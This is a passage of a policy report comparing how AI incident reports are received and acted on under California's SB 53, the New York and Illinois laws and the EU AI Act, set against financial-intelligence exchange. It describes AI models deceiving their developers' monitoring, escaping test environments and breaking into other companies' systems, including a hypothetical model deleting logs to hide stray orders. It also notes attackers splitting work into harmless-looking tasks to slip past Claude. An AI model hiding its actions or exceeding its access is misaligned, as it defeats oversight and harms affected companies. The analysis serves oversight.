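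Under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange between Financial Intelligence Units* (2013, since revised), units should exchange information freely, on request and unprompted, "on the basis of reciprocity", so a unit that never answers others can expect little help in return.

The receiving unit also needs the sender's consent before it passes the information on, for example to its own police. The sender may have an investigation or an informant to protect. In a brochure, the Egmont Group (2025) advises its members to ask for this consent in the original request when a case is urgent, and to send an interim reply if a full answer will take more than 30 days.

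The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) reviews how well this works in 23 jurisdictions, mostly in Europe. It draws on international assessors' evaluations from 2015 to 2024, so some of the ratings are old.

| Rating | International cooperation | Use of financial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 |
| Substantial | 14 | 5 |
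| Moderate | 8 | 15 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Countries were rated better at cooperating with each other than at using the intelligence they had. The cooperation rating also covers extradition and legal assistance between courts, so it doesn't measure the units alone. Even where cooperation was rated substantial, some units took several months to reply. Few units sent information without being asked, a weakness the European Commission also found in the passenger units.

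The exchange rules caused some of the delays. Units hesitated to share information when they were unsure whether a partner would reciprocate, and some relied too heavily on formal agreements. In San Marino, the only jurisdiction with a high rating for cooperation, waiting for foreign consent slowed domestic investigations.

### What an AI unit could borrow

A rule that governments need the host state's consent before using or passing on a report would suit AI reports well. A host state might be willing to tell other governments that a model had escaped its test environment, but not if the details could reach a rival developer or a foreign intelligence service. But waiting for consent could be dangerous if the same model was running in the receiving country. The host state could consent in advance to certain uses, such as warning a power grid operator, and require a request for anything else.

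A secure channel is at least as important for AI reports as for bank reports, because a detailed incident report may explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. The Egmont Group's experience suggests that units also need staff to answer requests and a clear rule about what to send without being asked.

FinCEN receives reports from about 324,000 registered institutions and other filers, whereas an AI unit would deal with a handful of frontier developers. Its staff could read every report, call the developer and ask for logs, so the model's assumption that a report conveys only a bare warning would not hold. The unit could still receive too many reports if developers let automated monitors file one whenever an agent does something odd. Over-reporting could also happen within a single document, since a developer afraid of leaving something out could bury one serious incident among hundreds of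 trivial ones. Takáts notes that the average annual report of a large American company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000.

Low reporting is also harder to interpret when there are few developers. Freigang and colleagues compared Cyprus with other financial centres and found that its firms file unusually few reports for the amount of financial business they do abroad. With only five developers to compare, a unit could not easily tell whether the one that reports least is careful or secretive.

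Takáts's case for lower fines is harder to apply to AI developers. Takáts assumes that the reporting party is an honest informant with no stake in the crime, but a developer would usually be reporting on its own product.

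## California, New York and Illinois: state offices that receive AI reports

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required frontier developers to report certain incidents involving their own models to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES is the nearest thing to a working screening unit for AI, although it is a state office and not a national one. It mainly coordinates disaster response, and it also runs the state's homeland security programmes and emergency phone system. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar to SB 53.

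SB 53 is milder than its predecessor, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build in a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to require the use of outside evaluators, but they later removed that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS. The final version mostly requires companies to disclose information.

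### Who has to report

SB 53 covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one that it intends to take past that figure. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its main training run and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so SB 53 applies even though the main run alone is below the threshold.

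Every developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have further duties. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

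SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the threshold would break the law if it hid an incident, but it would face no civil penalty under the act.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
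2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. A "loss of control" of a frontier model leads to somebody's death or physical injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

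The first kind of incident excludes most thefts of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this heading. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also covers property damage or loss, but that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, not what companies must report.

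The second kind depends on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
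- evade the control of its developer or user

Harm from the "materialization" of such a risk most naturally means that the disaster has happened. A lawyer might argue that a smaller harm is enough if the model did one of the three listed things, but then the figures of 50 people and $1 billion would have little purpose. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model committed 10,000 unconnected frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

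Only the fourth kind can cover a near miss, because it requires no injury or damage. CalMatters omits it when describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The fourth kind is still narrow, because the model has to deceive its own developer, not just another company, and the deception has to indicate a greater risk of catastrophe.

The four stray orders in the invented Company A case would not qualify. Nobody stole weights or was injured, and the losses were far below $1 billion. The model used a password it should not have, but it did not deceive Company A.

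Suppose instead that the model had deleted the log entries for those orders to hide them from the engineers. That would be deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, in a test that was not designed to provoke it. The argument would then be about "materially increased catastrophic risk". Company A could argue that cancelled orders have nothing to do with mass deaths. An official could answer that a model that hides what it has done would be dangerous in a job with higher stakes. But the official could not make this argument if Company A had decided that the event did not qualify and filed nothing.

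### Deadlines and risk summaries

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police or another public safety agency, so Cal OES could learn of the most urgent cases after another agency does. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to.

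The reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its tests poorly can go a long time without owing a report. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents and to do what they wrote, but it leaves the standard of monitoring to each company. OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its August 2026 proposal to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI made the proposal after its own models had done something similar.

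Whether or not an incident has occurred, a large developer sends Cal OES a summary of internal risk every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and tells the agency about in writing. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model in its own research, out of public view, for months before releasing it. But the company bases each summary on its own assessment, which SB 53 gives Cal OES no right to see.

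### What happens to a report at Cal OES

Developers and members of the public file reports through an online portal. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal and places it in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of the office that deals with cyber threats. The form must cover at least the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the developer to attach logs or name the organisations affected.

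Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers and may review reports from the public. SB 53 sets no criteria or deadline for this review and does not require the office to act on the result. Passenger information units, by contrast, receive every booking and apply fixed criteria themselves. The only fixed criterion in California is the definition of a critical safety incident, which the developer first applies to its own conduct.

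*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats how to sort incident information as one of the choices California has to make early. Cal OES could therefore write its own criteria. For example, it could prioritize cases in which a model hid its actions over cases in which an outsider misused a model. The statute does not seem to prevent this, but criteria could only help with the reports that developers choose to file.

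The governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to run both the incident portal and the channel for risk summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES as a whole had a proposed budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving the item open, so the final figures may differ.

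Two people could read everything that a handful of developers send, but understanding it is harder, since an incident report may depend on how a particular model behaves over a long series of steps. Cal OES has recruited at least one specialist, who had contributed to *Trust but Verify*. Another contributor went to Anthropic and an adviser on the report went to OpenAI, so the state seems to be hiring from the same small group of people as the companies that report to it.

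Under SB 53, Cal OES or the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but neither has to. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list of recipients does not mention other US states, foreign governments, rival developers or the company that a model has broken into. If Company A had to report and its supplier was in Canada, SB 53 would not require anyone to warn the supplier.

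The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. Cal OES must also restrict the reports on internal use to staff who need to see them. This secrecy may make developers more willing to write frankly, but it does not give them limited-use protection, a rule against using a report to punish whoever filed it. Cal OES can send a report to the Attorney General, who can sue if it shows that a large developer ignored its own safety framework. Banks face a similar problem when a suspicion report shows how slowly they acted.

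### Who can ask for more

SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to demand documents, enter a company's offices or question its staff. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more positive and say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The text of SB 53 fits ARI's description better, at least for the office that receives the reports.

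The Attorney General has more power. Around the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His department had already opened a formal investigation into the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face. The subpoena is part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the company said it looked forward to providing the information.

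The governor's budget proposal also favoured enforcement, giving the Department of Justice eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53 in the first year, four times as many positions as Cal OES. The arrangement could work well if the two offices cooperate closely, with Cal OES reading reports and the Department of Justice demanding evidence. It would work badly for incidents that never become public, because the Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect a company.

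Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold for a large developer. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file suspicion reports. If the Attorney General discovered one hidden incident in ten, a developer that stayed silent would face an expected penalty of at most $100,000 per incident, assuming each counted as one violation. Damage to its reputation might cost the developer much more than the penalty, whether it reported an incident or was caught hiding one.

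Employees are the most likely source of information that the company has not approved. If a "covered employee" has reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, the developer may not stop the employee from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority, or punish the employee for doing so. If the employee proves in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

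The term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed Company A's orders while fixing a server might fall outside it, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer. Anyone may file a report through Cal OES's portal, but SB 53 does not list Cal OES as a recipient of these protected disclosures.

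### The record so far, and calls for a wider definition

There seems to be no public count of the reports Cal OES received in 2026. Its portal page gives no figure, and an August copy of its *Reports to the Legislature* lists no report on AI incidents, though none was due yet. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, using anonymised and combined information. The Attorney General must publish similar information about whistleblowers' disclosures.

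Cal OES's first report may be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened, whether the incidents fell outside the definition, or whether a developer failed to report one. Keeping developers anonymous will also be difficult because there are so few of them. If the report included a single case of a model escaping control, anyone who follows AI news could probably guess which developer was involved.

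In September Newsom asked two state agencies, including Cal OES, to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters, he wanted advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to what companies must report, on independent checks of their safety frameworks, and on a kill switch. Opinion had changed quickly, since a CSIS analysis running through June had found little support for a kill switch.

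On 18 November, the Governor of California's office announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53 itself defines a critical safety incident, so changing the definition would take a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 applies to, but it has no such duty for the definition of an incident.

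The legislature could easily widen the definition by removing the words about death and injury from the first and third kinds of incident, so that developers had to report any theft of weights or any loss of control. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so without the injury requirement, a developer might have to decide whether an agent that opened the wrong file had escaped control. Legislators would need to specify how serious the act must be, or whether it must reach a system outside the company.

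### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, basing it on the California and New York laws (KPMG, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical. The laws differ mainly in who receives the reports, how soon, and who checks the company's work.

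| Law | Signed | Key start date | Incident reports go to | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Cal OES, within 15 days (24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk) | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mid-2026 | 2028 for audits | State authorities | Compulsory every year for large developers |

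New York gives companies 72 hours to report, a fifth of California's 15 days. A company may know very little after three days, so its first report will often need correcting. But a report that arrives two weeks after a model broke into someone's system is of little use in stopping the intrusion.

Which office receives the reports may matter as much as the deadline. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with companies that are reluctant to disclose problems. Cal OES has more experience with emergencies. Neither office has done much work on AI, and both states will have to find people who understand the models.

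New York also requires developers to register. California has no register, although Cal OES should be able to identify the large developers from their regular risk summaries. A company could escape notice in California if it trained a model above the threshold without announcing it, or if its revenue was too low for it to have to submit summaries. According to CSIS, New York's law lacks protections for whistleblowers, which makes it more dependent on what companies disclose.

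Illinois made the largest addition by requiring large developers to have an independent auditor examine them every year from 2028. California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluations before their laws were final, and only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An auditor could compare a company's records with what the company has told the state, which no receiving office can do on its own. But audits will come long after most incidents, and their usefulness will also depend on whether auditors can see logs and failed tests or only the finished safety documents.

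One incident may lead to reports in all three states. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to tell New York or Illinois what it has received, so officials in each state could study the same event without knowing what the others had asked. For simplicity, companies may follow the strictest rule everywhere, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects. New York's 72-hour deadline would then become the norm, and an audit done for Illinois would cover work that affects the whole country.

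### Accepting a federal standard

California has a procedure for letting a federal reporting system take the place of its own. It works like this:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
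2. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard instead.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with its incident-reporting rules as far as it meets the federal ones. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53.
4. If the federal document no longer meets the conditions, Cal OES must revoke its regulation, and the developer goes back to California's rules.

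A guidance document can qualify, so California could make voluntary federal advice binding on developers that opt in. Some pending federal bills copy the state definitions, but a bill could not qualify until it became law. The October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents might qualify, but Cal OES would have to decide whether its reporting standards are as strict as the state's.

The federal standard does not have to require developers to send any reports to California. If developers switched to a federal system, Cal OES might stop receiving incident reports directly and have to rely on the federal government to pass them on. It would still receive the summaries of internal risk, which contain companies' predictions about their models, because the substitution applies only to incident reporting.

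Federal opposition could also end the state systems without replacing them. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress to override many of them. KPMG considers it unclear whether letting companies follow federal rules would protect the state laws from such a challenge. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, nevertheless calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard and calls this approach "reverse federalism".

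## The European AI Office: notifications, model reports and serious incidents

The European AI Office is a department of the European Commission in Brussels. Like Cal OES, it receives reports from frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents from those companies, test their models and fine them.

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act calls these companies providers. Providers of the most capable models must notify the AI Office when a model has crossed the compute threshold, send it a safety report before release, and report serious incidents to it.

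### Notice that a model has crossed the threshold

In the Act, systemic risk is the risk that the most capable models could do harm widely enough to affect the EU market, public safety or society as a whole. According to the law firm Steptoe (2024), a model can fall into the systemic-risk category either by crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or because the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

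*Article 52*, in the European Commission's current text, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can bring the deadline forward by months. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

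The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros and notes that the Commission may update the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current. If it discovers a model that nobody has notified it about, it can add the model by its own decision.

### A provider that contests the label

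Suppose Company B reserves 5,000 chips for 70 days, starting on 1 April. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Company B expects to use 40% of that speed.

5,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 6,048,000 s ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run will cross the threshold on its 58th day, 28 May. But Company B can calculate this when it settles the plan on 1 March, so its notice is due by 15 March, before training starts.

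Company B thinks its model will be harmless. It is spending most of the compute on speech in 200 languages, and it expects the model to be poor at programming, biology and working as an agent. Article 52 allows a provider to argue in its notification that a model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. But on 15 March there is no model to test, so Company B can only offer forecasts, for instance ones based on smaller versions it has already trained.

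Company B bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the company's arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the model counts as one with systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Officials can apply the compute threshold mechanically, but to decide on an exception they must judge a model that may not exist yet.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, Company B owes only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission could still designate the model later using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

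- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which officials may estimate from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access
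- the number of registered end users

Annex XIII does not rank these criteria or explain how to combine them, and its only numerical threshold is the 10,000 businesses. The presumption would not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the Commission could still designate the model because it was popular and highly autonomous.

If the Commission designated the model on 1 September, the provider could ask for a reassessment from 1 March, with "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission kept the designation on 1 May, the provider could ask again from 1 November. Article 52 provides this procedure for models the Commission has designated, but does not mention models that were over the threshold and whose providers failed to rebut the presumption. Company B might therefore have to go to court.

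### Alerts from the scientific panel

A panel of independent experts can also prompt a designation. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons. The panel may include information it gathered itself, so an alert doesn't depend on what the developer chose to report.

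The Commission "may" use its powers to look into an alert, but it is not obliged to. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states.

In 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began, according to MLex. But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* records, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

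### The model report

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks but gives little detail on how. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides that detail, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties by other adequate means, according to the text at activeMind.legal.

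Signatories must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, the report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks. These risks include loss of human control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical or biological weapons.

Company A does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so an official can check whether the company followed them but has no common limit to apply to every developer.

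The AI Office can still compare later incidents with the model report. Serious incidents and near misses are both grounds for updating the report, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a company that trains businesses in AI compliance. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years and incident reports for at least five.

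### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under Article 3(49) (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as serious only if it "directly or indirectly" leads to harm to people's lives or health, to critical infrastructure, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment.

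DLA Piper criticises the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. For example, the Act gives no figure for "serious" property damage. California's $1 billion threshold is very high, but a company can tell whether a loss exceeds it.

The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model caused, or may reasonably have caused, the harm.

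| Event | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety group, adds that the developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a developer learned of a serious breach on 1 September, its first report would be due by 6 September and an update by 4 October. If it resolved the breach on 20 October, its final report would be due by 19 December. Reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause, which is much more than California's "short and plain statement".

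As in California, a company that monitors its models badly will become aware of incidents late. To limit this, the Code requires signatories to check news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and to let users and other outsiders report incidents to them.

The five-day deadline is for cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms listed in Article 3(49). A developer whose model broke into another company's servers but did little damage could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred and no deadline applied. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the break-in at Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

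OpenAI has also reported an incident that was probably below the threshold, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis could not match the takeover to any of the four harms. The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received a serious incident report about the takeover, but did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under.

Hennis thinks the Code made filing easier by having signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This is weaker than limited-use protection, because it does not stop the Commission from using the facts in a report to open an investigation. OpenAI also had a reputational reason to file, because it had just said that it needed to disclose more.

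The Act does not mention near misses, and the Code mainly calls for companies to consider them in their own risk assessments. If Company A's four stray orders undermined its last risk assessment, the company might have to update its model report, and the AI Office could learn of the orders from the update.

### Models that are still in testing

Company A's model was also unreleased, so the Act may not cover the episode at all. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can still apply once a company uses a system internally, for instance if staff in the EU use its output.

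Under Apollo's reading, an unreleased model could be covered if its developer uses it for real work, but probably not if it is only being tested, like Company A's. This gap is awkward because many of the incidents that worried EU officials in 2026 happened during tests.

The Commission seems to take a broader view. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that companies always have to report incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She gave agents that had escaped from test environments as examples.

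### National authorities and high-risk systems

The AI Office shares supervision with national authorities. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including most of those the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants.

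Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national office that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. As SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* shows, the report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. Shorter limits apply in the most serious cases. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. The AI Office has no comparable duty to act when it receives an incident report about a model.

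Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a triage tool that runs on another company's general-purpose model, and a patient dies after the tool sends them home. The tool's provider would report to the French authority. If the model contributed to the death and has systemic risk, the model's provider would report to the AI Office, and each report might contain only part of the explanation.

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. These are the dates now in force:

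| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including notices and incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

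Article 73 itself was set to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Because the main duties have been postponed, national authorities will probably receive few reports on high-risk systems before December 2027.

Information moves more reliably from the member states to Brussels than in the other direction. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident reported under Article 73, whether or not they have acted on it. For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires the provider to inform national authorities only "as appropriate". The AI Office must tell the AI Board about formal steps it takes after a qualified alert, such as a demand for documents, but Article 90 does not require it to circulate the incident reports.

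If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the AI Office has 30 days to send whatever information it considers relevant. The standard for passenger information units is about as vague, and it produced little sharing.

### Incidents that involve several systems

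In September 2025 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* for comment, with a reporting template. The guidance describes Article 73 reports partly as an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes a single system that fails once. It gives the example of German fuel stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. It also cites a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, none of which would clearly have been reportable on its own.

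The Act's definition is broader than the draft guidance because it includes harm that a system causes "indirectly". That could cover a chain of events in which one agent misleads another and the second shuts down a pump. The fuel case is harder to cover because each algorithm worked as its maker intended, so neither company had a malfunction to report, and higher prices are not obviously one of the four harms. Better guidance could include an instruction for companies to look for interactions between systems, but it could not add a new harm to the law.

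The critics describe the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026. Commission guidelines normally only interpret a law, so the binding duty would come from Article 73.

The Commission does not appear to have answered the objection publicly. In August 2026 it opened new reporting channels, which address part of another complaint, that the draft offered no route for whistleblowers and other outsiders.

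The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of agents, but they all came from OpenAI, so it was clear which company should report. If agents from two developers had caused the damage together, each might have seen only its own agents' half of the exchange, and that half might have looked harmless.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The British testing institute had already examined Mythos.

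Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to require documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also order a provider to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

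The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is few for models that take many people to test, but far more than the two positions proposed for Cal OES. The Commission also announced 38 more staff for the AI Office as a whole, according to Associated Press reporting in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

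The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers and was close to the process. In one set of requests, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

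The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. It is less clear how far this applies to general-purpose models. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied.

The Commission wants to examine advanced models itself rather than rely on these answers alone. In September it said it was building secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

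On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Both companies had told the Commission about their summer incidents before going public, and both had filed incident reports. Virkkunen still said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her explaining that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A stricter reporting rule would not help with incidents a company has not noticed, but a duty to monitor better might. Virkkunen described formal investigations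 as a possible next step.

Critics want the Commission to move faster. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including compute figures and test results. Verification would also help with notices like Company B's, where the AI Office otherwise has only the company's own calculations.

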